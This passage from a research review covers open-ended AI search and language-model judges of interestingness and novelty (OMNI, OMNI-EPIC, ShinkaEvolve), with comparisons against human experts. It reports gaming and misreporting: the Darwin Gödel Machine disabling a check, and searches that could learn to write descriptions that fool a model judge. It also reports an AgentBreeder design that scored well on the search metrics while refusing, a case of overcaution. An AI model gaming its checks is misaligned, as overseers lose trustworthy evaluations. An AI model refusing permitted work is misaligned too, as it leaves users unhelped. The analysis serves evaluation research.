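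*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) defines an open-ended system as one that keeps producing things an observer could not have predicted from the earlier ones. It argues that testing today's designs for safety therefore reveals little about later ones, and that an approval can become outdated without anyone noticing. This seems right, and it applies to any search in which a safe parent can have an unsafe child. Retesting every design is feasible for a set of 207 but impossible to complete if the search never ends.

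Sheth and colleagues also claim that safety, speed and novelty form a trilemma, in which improving any two necessarily worsens the third. This claim is much less well supported. Their example is the software agent OpenClaw, whose library of add-on skills grew past 5,400 within 60 days of launch while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it. The example shows security lagging behind rapid growth, but it doesn't show that the lag is unavoidable. They suggest mild measures, such as limiting how much each new design may differ from the last, and don't want broad restrictions on open-ended research.

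The best counterargument is that weaknesses exist whether or not anyone looks for them, and a varied archive is a good way to find them. A search that keeps only its top scorer reveals just one way of doing well. Rosser and Foerster want to find both the designs that strengthen safety and those that undermine it before anyone deploys them. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) treats open-ended search as an aggressive form of exploration and suggests that safe-exploration methods from reinforcement learning might apply to it. Sheth and colleagues accept that such searches can make models more robust, but argue that they can also produce failures nobody has tested for.

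An archive also records where each design came from. *Evolution Under Fire* keeps every design it has tested in a family tree, and its diagnostic model can read the whole tree before proposing a change. Such a record made it possible to trace the Darwin Gödel Machine's disabled check to a particular edit. Sheth and colleagues still list poor traceability among the dangers of open-ended systems, because small early differences can grow and make an outcome hard to reproduce or explain.

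Both points can be true. A family tree shows which edit came before a change in behavior, but not whether the edit caused it or whether a second run would go the same way. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest measuring repeatability by copying a search partway through, continuing the copies with different random seeds, and seeing how far apart they end up. AgentBreeder's results don't show how repeatable its defensive searches are, because each benchmark had only one defensive run.

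The case for varied archives also depends on measuring the right things. AgentBreeder's archive held the refusing design along with its code and scores, but the design looked successful on the two scores that guided the search, and only the separate helpfulness test revealed the problem.

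## OMNI: letting a language model decide what is interesting

A search that rewards difference can still produce nothing worthwhile. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune (2023) proposed using a language model to judge what is worth pursuing, because the model's training text contains so much of what people have written about what interests and bores them.

OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness) and its successor, OMNI-EPIC, use a language model to select interesting tasks for a learning agent to practice, without changing the agent's design. But the "interestingly new" prompt in Meta Agent Search relies on the same idea, and a later system, ShinkaEvolve, uses a model to judge programs, including agent designs.

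### New, learnable and trivial

An agent that learns without a fixed goal needs a rule for choosing what to practice. One sensible rule is to pick tasks with high learning progress, meaning tasks on which its success rate is changing, since these are neither too easy nor too hard.

A kitchen robot could make progress forever by laying out silverware in slightly different arrangements, because a large enough space of tasks contains endless such variations. Each arrangement is new and the robot can learn it, but it would be better off learning to cook.

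Other formulas fail in other ways. One rewards an agent for seeing things it predicts badly, so the agent can watch television static indefinitely and learn nothing, because static is unpredictable. A distance measure like the one in novelty search doesn't reward noise in quite the same way, but it can reward minor changes if they happen to count as large distances. Counting how often the agent has seen something has a similar weakness. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) point out in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* that when there are more possible things than an agent can ever meet, the count depends entirely on which of them the programmer treats as the same.

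### Two better formal definitions

Schmidhuber (2008) argued in *Driven by Compression Progress* that data is interesting to an observer while the observer is learning to compress it better. The compressed length is usually the length of the observer's model plus the length of the data when described using that model.

Suppose an agent's records, including a new puzzle, take 10,000 bits. The agent then finds a 200-bit rule that shortens the records to 9,000 bits. The total, including the rule, is now 9,200 bits, so the puzzle yielded 800 bits of progress. Static would yield none because no rule shortens it, and one more arrangement of silverware would yield almost none because the agent's existing rules already cover it.

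This deals with both problems in principle, but the agent has to train on a task before anyone can measure its progress. A search with a thousand candidate tasks would have to train the agent on all of them to find out which were worth training on. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore ask how well past progress predicts future progress. They prove that the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one, and they found the same trend in experiments with three very simple kinds of computer. Their result is a reason to drop a task that has stalled, but it is little help in judging a task the agent hasn't started.

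The other definition comes from Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. An observer watches a system produce one item after another and tries to predict the later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

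- Novelty: for any t and any later item T, there is a still later item T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). Something harder to predict is always on its way.
- Learnability: if t < t′ < T, then ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T). Seeing more of the history always helps.

A television showing static fails the novelty criterion. The observer gradually learns that every picture is random, and after that no picture is harder to predict than any other. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, it can stay novel but fails the learnability criterion, because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

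The definition is precise, except that what counts as interesting depends on how the observer measures error. The silverware matters a great deal if the error includes the exact position of every fork, but it soon stops mattering if the error includes only which skills the robot has. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the choice to the observer. The definition also applies to a whole sequence, so it doesn't provide a score for choosing the next task.

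### How OMNI picks a task

OMNI combines a formula for learning progress with a language model's judgment of what is interesting. At regular intervals during training, the program does the following:

1. It tests the agent on every task and adjusts each success rate for what random actions would achieve.
2. It keeps two running averages of each success rate, one that reacts quickly and one that lags behind. The gap between them is the task's learning progress. A falling success rate counts too, so the agent goes back to tasks it is forgetting.
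3. It puts the task with the highest success rate on a list of interesting tasks. The language model then says which of the remaining tasks are boring, given that the agent can already do the ones on the list. The program adds the best remaining task to the list and repeats this until it has sorted every task.
4. It multiplies the sampling weight of each boring task by 0.001 and draws the next practice tasks at random according to the weights.

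Before comparing the averages in step 2, the program transforms them with

f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1 × (1 − 2p))

which magnifies changes at low success rates. A gap between 10% and 20% comes out as 0.19 and a gap between 80% and 90% as 0.015, so the program gives about thirteen times as much credit for early progress on a hard task.

The judge sharply reduces the time the agent spends practicing boring tasks. Suppose there are 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones, all with the same learning progress. The agent would spend 86% of its practice on boring tasks without the judge and 0.6% with it.

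### What the agents learned

Zhang and colleagues compared OMNI with choosing tasks uniformly at random and with choosing them by learning progress alone. They ran each method ten times in three simulated worlds.

Crafter is a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which an agent gathers materials and makes tools. The researchers treated 15 of the game's tasks as interesting and added 90 boring variants that changed only a number, such as "collect 7 wood". They also added 1,023 impossible tasks to waste the time of any method that didn't track progress. GPT-3 judged which tasks were interesting.

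BabyAI is a grid of small rooms where the agent follows up to five instructions in a row, such as going to an object and then opening a door. GPT-4 judged which of the 1,364 tasks were interesting.

AI2-THOR is a realistic 3D kitchen with no fixed list of tasks. Here GPT-4 proposed new tasks that were learnable and interesting, based on which ones the agent could and couldn't do, and wrote the code to check whether the agent had succeeded. The other two methods used randomly generated tasks.

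The table shows the median number of tasks learned. A task counted as learned once its success rate reached 20% in Crafter and BabyAI, or 60% in AI2-THOR.

| World | Random choice | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, interesting and boring tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

On the interesting Crafter tasks, the average success rate was 78% with OMNI, 52% with learning progress alone and 10% with random choice. OMNI's agents also learned more of the boring tasks, although they hardly practiced them. This is probably because an agent has to collect a lot of wood to make advanced tools. In BabyAI, the doubling from four tasks to eight was a small improvement, since the average success rate over all tasks rose only from 0.59% to 0.75%.

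The AI2-THOR result provides the least evidence about interestingness. Random tasks there could require up to ten different kitchen states in sequence, and most were too hard for the agent. GPT-4's tasks were much easier, so OMNI might have won by the same margin if the prompt had asked only for learnable tasks.

In Crafter, GPT-3 also had help from three worked examples in its prompt. One of them labelled "collect 2 wood" and "collect 3 wood" as boring for an agent that could collect wood. The experiment then tested whether GPT-3 would reject repeats of this kind. The result is still useful because it shows that GPT-3 could apply the rule across the whole list, but the rule came from the researchers as well as from GPT-3's training.

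To test the judge, Zhang and colleagues replaced its judgments with their own labels, which made almost no significant difference in Crafter and BabyAI. The judge was therefore about as useful as its designers' own opinions. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the judge agrees with people in general. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) criticizes exploring agents as a group for taking interestingness from a model without checking it against what people select.

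All the boring tasks in these tests were redundant. None was new but pointless, like walking in a circle while holding a sword. The experiments therefore show that a language model can spot repetition, but not that it can tell whether a new task is worth the effort, which is the other half of what "interesting" means in this field.

### Compounds and synonyms

Two more Crafter experiments changed which tasks counted as boring. In one, the researchers added 105 compound tasks, such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". OMNI learned 96 tasks, compared with 67 for learning progress alone and 101 with the researchers' own labels.

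OMNI also tested a distance measure on the same tasks. The measure turned each task description into an embedding, grouped similar ones, and counted a task as boring if it fell into the same group as one already on the list. It did as well as the language model when the only distractors were numerical repeats, but significantly worse with compound tasks. For example, an agent that can already collect wood and stone will learn more from "collect coal" than from "collect wood and stone". But the distance measure can rate the compound task as newer because its description is longer, while "collect coal" has the same form as "collect wood". This comparison is the paper's best evidence for using a judge instead of a formula, though the formula it tested was simple.

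In the other experiment, the researchers added synonyms, so that "gather wood" and "collect wood" were separate tasks with the same goal. The judge labelled the synonyms boring, as most people would. This was wrong because the agent had no knowledge of English and had to learn each phrase from scratch. OMNI learned 307 tasks, compared with 302 for learning progress alone and 389 with the researchers' labels. The total rose to 393 after the researchers added a sentence to the prompt explaining that the agent didn't understand synonyms.

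The fix was easy, but someone first had to notice the problem by comparing the judge's decisions with labels that a larger system wouldn't have. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving the judge the agent's success rates so that it can find such problems itself, and they report promising first attempts with GPT-3 and GPT-4.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber raise the same problem as a general objection to OMNI. The judge in effect predicts what a human would want to learn next, but a machine with a different architecture and different knowledge may learn most from something else. They also doubt that a language model can tell promising directions from dead ends in fields that people haven't explored. They accept that OMNI works in practice. Their objection matters less when the learner is a language model trained on human text, since a coding agent probably has more in common with its judge than a Crafter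 agent has with GPT-3.

### OMNI-EPIC: writing the tasks as code

In most of OMNI's experiments, the tasks came from a fixed list, and even the kitchen had a fixed set of objects. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) removed this limit by having language models write each task as a program, including the simulated world, the reward and the test for success. In principle this allows any task that a computer can simulate, but the experiments used one physics simulator and a small R2D2 robot with six actions.

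The system stores its tasks in an archive, and each round works as follows:

1. The program picks an archived task at random and retrieves the ones most similar to it, both solved and failed.
2. A language model reads these and proposes a new task that should be learnable and interesting.
3. A language model writes the code, with up to five attempts to fix errors.
4. A second judge compares the new task with the most similar ones in the whole archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly different.
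5. The robot trains on the task, starting from what it learned on the closest task it has solved. If it fails, the program can revise the task and try again.
6. The task goes into the archive as solved or failed.

Step 4 includes a judge because the model in step 2 receives only a small part of the archive. Faldor and colleagues compare this to research, where people get ideas from a few papers and then search the literature to check whether those ideas are new. They suspect that working from only part of the archive helps creativity, which fits El and colleagues' finding that a meta agent did no better when it received every earlier design.

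In a long run without training, the system produced 200 tasks, from kicking balls into goals to clearing debris from a building site while avoiding a bulldozer. In one of five shorter runs with training, the second judge rejected one of 23 tasks, and the robot learned 16 of the rest and failed at six. Nearly all the selection in that run therefore came from the prompt that asked for interesting tasks.

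It may also have missed one. In tasks 18 and 19 of that run, the robot has to push a two-meter cube into a target zone, first on a platform 50 meters square and then in an arena of the same size. The cubes have the same weight and the zones have the same radius. The main differences are where the robot starts and whether the episode ends when the cube arrives. Task 19 may be a revision of task 18 after a failed attempt, which the system allows. If it was a new task, it is another example of the silverware problem.

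In ablations, Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with one version that had no archive and another that had no judgment of interestingness. The full system did significantly better on both of their measures. To remove the judgment of interestingness, they skipped the judge and also dropped the request for interesting tasks from the prompt, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes.

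One measure placed the embedding of each task on a two-dimensional grid and counted the occupied cells. This is reasonable, but it rewards differences in wording and code whether or not they change what the robot learns. Each version was also run only three times. Even if all three runs of one version beat all three of another, the exact form of the test can't give a p-value below 0.05, so the reported significance depends on how the p-value was calculated.

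The other measure, with five runs per version, counted the tasks that the system created, that the robot solved and that a language model classed as interesting compared with earlier ones. The full system scored higher, but this result is close to circular because the system also uses language models to select interesting tasks.

In a human study, fifty people judged whether the robot had completed its tasks, not whether the tasks were interesting. They agreed with the automatic success test 72.7% of the time. Some of the disagreement is easy to explain from the published code. Task 18, for example, requires the whole cube to be inside the zone, but the program checks only the cube's center.

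### ShinkaEvolve: a judge for near-copies

Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) use a model judge for a more modest purpose in *ShinkaEvolve*, to avoid evaluating programs that are almost the same as earlier ones. Their company, Sakana AI, built this open-source system for evolving programs as an alternative to AlphaEvolve that needs far fewer attempts.

Before running a new program, the system computes an embedding of its code and compares it with the embeddings of the other programs in the same population. If the highest similarity is 0.95 or less, the system runs the program. Otherwise, a language model reads the code and decides whether the program is meaningfully different. If it isn't, the system rejects it.

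The judge evaluates only programs that fail the embedding check, so it can't reject an old idea written in new code. It can only rescue programs that look like copies but aren't, such as one in which a single changed number makes a large difference.

Lange and colleagues tested the filter on the problem of packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. Rejecting near-copies by embedding similarity alone improved results substantially over no filter. Adding the judge gave only "marginal improvements", and they conclude that embedding similarity is a good enough stand-in for novelty.

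That conclusion seems right for this job, but it doesn't contradict OMNI's result with compound tasks. There the judge decided which of many different tasks were worth learning, while here it only rechecked near-copies. The settings for the circle problem list GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, as the judge, and a stronger model might have helped more.

The researchers also used ShinkaEvolve to search for agent designs. Each design used GPT-4.1-nano to answer 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a high-school math contest, with at most ten model calls per problem. The search ran for 75 generations with the novelty filter on, this time with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

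The best design used seven calls. Three experts with different styles each solve the problem, a skeptical reviewer checks each solution, and an editor combines the results. It beat simple designs such as majority voting, and the gain carried over to stronger models and to the 2025 contest, which the search hadn't used. The idea isn't very novel, since panels of experts, reviews and a final synthesis also appear in the designs from Meta Agent Search and AgentBreeder. The paper has no ablation of the filter for this search, so the filter's effect on agent designs is unknown.

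In another experiment, on programming contests, Lange and colleagues did not use the filter and started from strong existing solutions. The search improved these solutions by about 2.3% on average but mostly stayed close to them. The lack of a filter may be part of the reason, although starting from a good program would also tend to keep the search nearby.

### Does a judge escape Goodhart's law?

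The main argument for OMNI is based on Goodhart's law. Zhang and colleagues say researchers have tried many formulas for novelty and interestingness, but optimizing them keeps producing things that satisfy the formula without being novel or interesting. People can recognize what is interesting without being able to define it. A language model has learned some of that ability from human writing, so a search can use the model's judgment instead of a formula.

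The judge's verdict is also a measure, so a search that selects for it will find some things that only look interesting. Zhang and colleagues accept this. They expect any model to show such faults once a system optimizes against it, and give the example of a task generator trained to produce tasks the judge rates as interesting. So they claim only that a model of human interests is a better measure than a formula.

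How soon the faults appear depends on how strongly the search selects for a high score. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats the measured score as the true goal plus an error, and compares how often each takes extreme values. Selecting harder continues to help if very good candidates are more common than very large errors, but if very large errors are more common, it eventually stops helping and in the worst case makes the result worse.

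Suppose a judge rates agent designs from 0 to 10. No design deserves more than an 8, and the judge is normally within one point of the correct rating. However, one design in 500 has a description so impressive that the judge gives it a 10 regardless of its quality. A search that picks the judge's favorite out of ten designs will nearly always get a good one, because there is only a 2% chance that an overrated design is among them. Although the judge is just as accurate, a search that picks the favorite out of 1,000 has an 86% chance of getting an overrated one.

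None of these experiments put much pressure on tasks to satisfy the judge. In Crafter and BabyAI, the tasks came from a fixed list, and nobody wrote them to get approval from GPT-3 or GPT-4. In OMNI-EPIC, tasks that pass the judge become examples for later proposals, which creates some pressure, but not much, because the judge rejects only one task in 23. The good results are therefore evidence that a judge works when tasks aren't optimized to exploit it, but they provide very little evidence about what happens over thousands of rounds.

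A search over agent designs would probably be a harder test. The meta agent writes each design's code and comments, and often its name, and a judge might read all of these. Meta Agent Search has already produced a "multimodal" agent that handled only text. If the archive kept the designs with the most convincing descriptions and the meta agent used them as examples, the meta agent could learn to write more convincing descriptions without producing better designs.

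The best protection in these systems is that selection never depends on the judge alone. In OMNI, a task also needs learning progress, which depends on what the agent does, so a task that sounds interesting gets little practice if the agent makes no progress on it. In ShinkaEvolve, the judge can waste an evaluation or block a good program, but it can't give a bad program a high score. These checks limit the harm from the judge's mistakes but don't eliminate it. Learning progress doesn't filter out trivial tasks, which is why OMNI needed a judge, and a benchmark has its own faults.

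Zhang and colleagues propose correcting the judge with human ratings whenever it starts to make mistakes, much as companies train chatbots on human feedback. That would probably help, but someone has to notice the mistakes first. OMNI-EPIC's measure of progress would be a poor way to detect them, because it also relies on a language model, which may well misjudge the same tasks.

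## Model judges of novelty compared with human experts

OMNI relies on a language model to judge what people would find interesting, so it matters how closely such a model's judgments match people's. Several studies have compared the two, mostly on prose, research ideas and math problems. None of those below includes expert ratings of the novelty of agent designs, so they are only indirect evidence about a search over designs.

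### Rare wording and creative wording

The most detailed comparison is *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 26 professional writers closely read passages of about 400 words, mainly fiction from the *New Yorker* and imitations by two open language models. For each highlighted expression, a writer judged whether it made sense on its own, made sense in context, and was novel. An expression counted as creative if it met all three criteria. The writers made 8,618 of these annotations.

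The researchers also measured how rare each expression's word sequences were in the models' training data. Rarer expressions were more often creative, but about 91% of the ratings in the rarest quarter did not meet the definition. Most common expressions would also have failed, since only about 7% of all annotations called an expression novel. A clearer weakness of rarity as a measure of creativity is that a quarter of the creative expressions were less rare than average. Some very rare expressions also did not fit, such as GPT-5's "whisper that embarrassed the chairs".

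Saakyan and colleagues then tested whether models could pick out the expressions that the writers had found novel. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's picks that are right with the share of the writers' picks that it finds. GPT-5 scored 41.3 out of 100 after seeing a few examples, compared with 9.6 for random picks, and the other four frontier models did about as well. Models fine-tuned on 60% of the annotations did worse than the frontier models. A perfect score wasn't possible because the writers disagreed with each other. Finding expressions that didn't fit their context was much harder. GPT-5 scored only 13.5 on that task, compared with 2.3 for random picks.

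On a separate set of paired passages, GPT-5's novelty ratings predicted which passage expert writers preferred, and did so slightly better than a measure of rare word sequences. Its ratings of poor fit did not predict the experts' preferences.

If the same holds for code, a model judge will more readily detect that a step in an agent is unusual than that it is pointless. For example, one AgentBreeder design revised its answers but never used the revisions. A benchmark can detect a step that breaks the agent, but not one that only wastes model calls.

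### Two studies with different conclusions

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, are more pessimistic. They tested four automatic measures on movie plots, problems that require unusual uses of everyday objects, and research papers. They counted plots as creative if people rather than models wrote them, solutions if they were unconventional, and papers if a conference accepted them. They matched the papers on reviewers' scores for soundness and presentation.

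The measures often disagreed about which items were more creative. The table shows average scores for two of them: the Creativity Index, which detects rare word sequences, and a model judge running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The creative items are listed first.

| Material | Creativity Index | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Movie plots | 0.72 / 0.53 | 2.69 / 2.02 |
| Object problems | 0.76 / 0.75 | 3.02 / 2.60 |
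| Research papers | 0.71 / 0.71 | 2.84 / 2.85 |

On the papers, the judge's scores for contribution correlated with the reviewers' scores at only 0.159, and the highest correlation for any model was 0.234. When Lu and colleagues asked whether a solution was "unconventional" instead of "conventional", about 20% of the judge's verdicts contradicted its earlier ones.

They also turned the scores into yes-or-no verdicts, which were right for 51% of the plots and 54% of the papers, hardly better than guessing. The result for the plots reflects the cutoff more than the judge. The judge called only three of 300 plots creative, all written by people, but the average scores of the two groups were about one standard deviation apart, so a search that ranks candidates could still use the scores. For the papers, the averages were nearly the same, although acceptance by a conference is a rough label for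 creativity.

Sen, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, report much better agreement. On 30 solutions to object problems, their model judge's novelty ranking correlated at 0.80 with the ranking by a majority of people.

They also measured how widely a model explores, using semantic entropy. The program samples ten possible next steps, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates

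H = −[p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …]

where p₁ is the first group's share of the probability, and so on. H is 0 if all ten steps mean the same and about 2.3 if they form ten equally likely groups. For 50 problems, three annotators compared three models and said which had the broader range of ideas. The measure's agreement with them was 0.56 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A measure based on cosine similarity reached 0.49, and measures of repeated wording reached 0.34 to 0.37.

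In their last test, Sen and colleagues had judges assess whether solutions worked, not whether they were new. A panel of GPT-4o agents with different roles agreed with the majority verdict of five people 84.7% of the time, as often as the best single annotator did. A single GPT-4o judge agreed 65% to 67% of the time.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Sen and colleagues' novelty judge compared solutions in pairs, which is probably easier than scoring each one separately. They also had no human ratings for research ideas, because collecting them would have required specialists. Lu and colleagues' judge did worst on research papers. Judging agent designs also takes specialist knowledge, so Lu and colleagues' weaker results are probably the better guide to how a model would do at it.

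Newer models still have this problem with research ideas. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) compared models' novelty scores with human ones on a scale from 1 to 5. The models were given the related papers, and their scores were off by about one point on average. But a judge that always answered 3 would be off by only 1.2 points if the human scores were evenly spread, and by less if most were near the middle. The models also repeatedly rated ideas with no novelty as somewhat novel.

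*Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) used the same 1,381 ideas to test six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. The models' main fault was avoiding very low and very high scores, which a search needs in order to reject copies and recognize the rare idea that is really new.

### How good is the human standard?

Experts can also misjudge an idea they have only read about. In an earlier study, experts rated research ideas from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet as more novel than ideas from human researchers. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones, assigned at random. Each project took about 100 hours. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then rated the results from 1 to 10.

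| Rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas fell significantly further than the human ideas on every rating. They ended up below the human ideas, but that difference could be due to chance. Even their novelty rating fell by a point, although the researchers weren't allowed to change the proposed methods substantially. For most ratings, the scores before and after the ideas were carried out were only weakly correlated. A model judge that agreed perfectly with experts about written proposals would therefore still be a poor guide to which ones are worth carrying out.

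This problem is smaller for agent designs because a program can measure how well each one works on a benchmark. But the benchmark doesn't show whether a low-scoring design is a stepping stone to better ones, and a model judge could help with that. Human ratings might not be the right standard for such a judge, since it is unclear whether experts can recognize a stepping stone in an agent's code. It would be better to compare the judge's ratings with how well each design's descendants perform, as Wang and colleagues did with benchmark scores for the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

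Even when it judges only novelty, a model can fail for three separate reasons. It may lack information about existing work, it may have the same biases as the model that produced the work, or it may be accurate on ordinary samples but not on those selected for scoring highly with it.

### Not knowing what already exists

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, told 13 experts to look for copying from existing work in 50 research documents written by AI. In 12 documents (24%), the experts found that the method matched existing work or borrowed heavily from it, and the source papers' authors confirmed this. The share was 36% when unconfirmed cases were included. Being told to look for copying may have made the experts too suspicious, and four times a source author lowered the rating by two points or more. The experts also didn't check human proposals in the same way, so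 the study doesn't show that AI copies more than people do.

One of the copies had passed the earlier study's expert review and an automatic check. It proposed a published method under new names, calling a weighted adjacency matrix a "resonance graph". The earlier reviewers had rated its novelty without searching for a source.

The usual remedy is to let the judge search the literature. To test this, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. The table shows how many of the copies each of two judges detected.

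| What the judge could see | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and papers from a search | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| Only the proposal | 1.3% | 32.7% |

Both judges were good at recognizing a copy when they had the source paper, so the main difficulty was finding that paper. But every proposal in the test was a copy, so the test doesn't show how often the judges would mistake an original proposal for a copy.

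Another remedy is to check the text against the training data. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures the share of a text's word sequences that do not appear in the model's training data, and combines it with a quality score from a model judge. It uses the harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. A text with 0.9 for originality and 0.1 for quality gets 0.18, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary average. The judge's quality scores correlated with human ratings at 0.53 to 0.62. But this check detects copied wording rather than copied ideas, so the "resonance graph" could pass it.

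Checking whether an agent design differs from the rest of the archive is easier than checking whether it is new to the field. The program has every earlier design on file, and OMNI-EPIC and ShinkaEvolve already compare new items with the most similar ones. This task is close to the first row of the table, while checking for novelty in the field is more like the second. Novelty in the field also matters less, because a published technique under a new name can improve an agent as much as an original one.

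### Sharing the generator's tastes

*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) points out that large evaluations of novelty judges have so far used ideas written by people. In a search over agent designs, a model usually writes what the judge reads, and some evidence suggests that judges are worse at assessing the novelty of model-written ideas.

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) compared research questions from real papers with the best of five questions generated by GPT-5.5. On 50 samples, human experts preferred the papers' questions, while model judges preferred GPT-5.5's. The experts often found GPT-5.5's questions narrow, like small changes to an existing paper. It is plausible that the model judges share GPT-5.5's taste, but choosing the best of five may also have favored questions that appeal to a judge.

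The researchers tried to detect this narrowness with embeddings. They expected narrow questions to be closer to the background papers, but the questions from real papers were closer. Judging novelty by embedding distance would therefore have led to the same mistake that the model judges made.

In *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025), 63 people with college math experience and 12 models rated how interesting 18 math problems were. Most of the problems came from school contests. The squared correlation between a model's average ratings and the human averages ranged from 0.48 to 0.78. Between two halves of the human group it was 0.72, so the best models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The set included at least one problem that is easy to recognize as dull, "What is 28 + 13?", which may have raised these correlations.

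Another 30 people then rated problems written by three of the models. The model judge that agreed with them best had a correlation of 0.336 (0.11 when squared), which was not statistically significant. The reported p-value implies that the comparison covered only about two dozen problems. The models that had agreed best with people on the human-written problems did no better than the others on these problems.

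Mishra and colleagues suggest that this may be because models and people write different kinds of problems. The models also tend to rate harder problems as more interesting. The squared correlation between a reasoning model's own ratings of difficulty and interest was at least 0.9, compared with an average of 0.47 for people. A judge with this tendency might rate complicated agent designs above simple ones that work equally well.

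As a remedy, Mishra and colleagues tested pooling several models. They scored each judge by how far the spread of its ratings was from the spread of human ratings, so lower is better. The best single model scored 12.4, and the best pool, three Mistral models and OpenAI's o3, scored 9.1. Two halves of the human group differed by 9.5. Pooling only OpenAI models hardly helped, and GPT-5 with o3 scored 20.6. A pool can therefore reproduce the variety of human opinion if its members differ enough, but they tested this only on human-written problems.

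Meta Agent Search has no such protection, because the same model writes each design and reviews its novelty.

### Pleasing the judge

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) describes a search that selects for a judge's approval. Language models write short texts, rate their quality and sort them into the cells of a MAP-Elites archive. One task was to write opinions about eating vegetables, sorted from negative to positive. Another was to write stories about a spy and a politician, sorted by genre or by how happily they ended.

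To score quality, the judge answers a yes-or-no question about the text. The score depends on the probability it gives to "yes". Each cell keeps only its highest-scoring text, so the search keeps pushing scores up.

The archive clearly beat the simpler methods over 2,000 iterations by the judge's scores. Six people from the research team and their colleagues then rated a sample of texts without knowing which method had produced them. Two people read each text. The table shows three of the methods, with 15 texts each. The last column is a version of the QD-score based on the readers' own ratings and categories.

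| Method | Quality, 1 to 5 | QD-score from readers |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating one fixed prompt | 4.13 | 0.767 |
| Keeping only the highest-scoring texts | 3.53 | 0.650 |
| MAP-Elites archive | 3.90 | 0.772 |

Human readers rated the archive's texts about as highly as those from repeating one fixed prompt, so the archive's large lead almost disappeared. They rated texts from the search that kept only the judge's favorites lower than those from the fixed prompt, and about the same as those from two other methods that didn't use the judge's scores to guide the search (3.30 and 3.50). The samples are small, but selecting only for the judge's approval did not clearly improve human ratings of quality.

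The judge agreed with a human reader on the kind of text 73% of the time, as often as two human readers agreed with each other. Its quality scores rose with the human ratings over most of the range, but between 0.995 and 1, the top of the scale, they were unrelated to those ratings. A search that keeps replacing texts with higher-scoring ones will collect many from that top range, though a test on ordinary texts could easily miss the problem.

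The gap was larger when the search started without hand-written examples. The judge's scores stayed about as high, but the average human rating fell from 3.90 to 2.23. Good starting examples therefore seem to limit the gap, perhaps because they keep the search close to the kind of text that the judge rates accurately.

Embedding similarity was even easier to exploit than the model judge. When the researchers scored texts by their similarity to the phrase "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods", the winning texts nearly repeated it. Readers gave these texts 1.7 on average, compared with 3.2 for texts from the search that used a model judge and started from the same examples. Each average comes from only five texts.

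The researchers also tried adding examples to the judge's prompt for sorting stories by genre. With eight examples, the human quality rating rose from 3.43 to 4.03, but the judge's agreement with readers about the genre fell from 80% to 57%. They also suggest, but didn't test, using several different models as judges, in the hope that they have different blind spots, and training the judge on human feedback so that it can detect texts written to exploit it.

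A benchmark prevents a judge from inflating an agent's quality score in this way, but the judge could still put the agent in the wrong cell. If a model sorted designs into cells by reading their code and comments, an ordinary design with a misleading description could get a cell to itself. Sorting designs by the tasks they solve would avoid this problem, but failing agents would still tend to look unusual.
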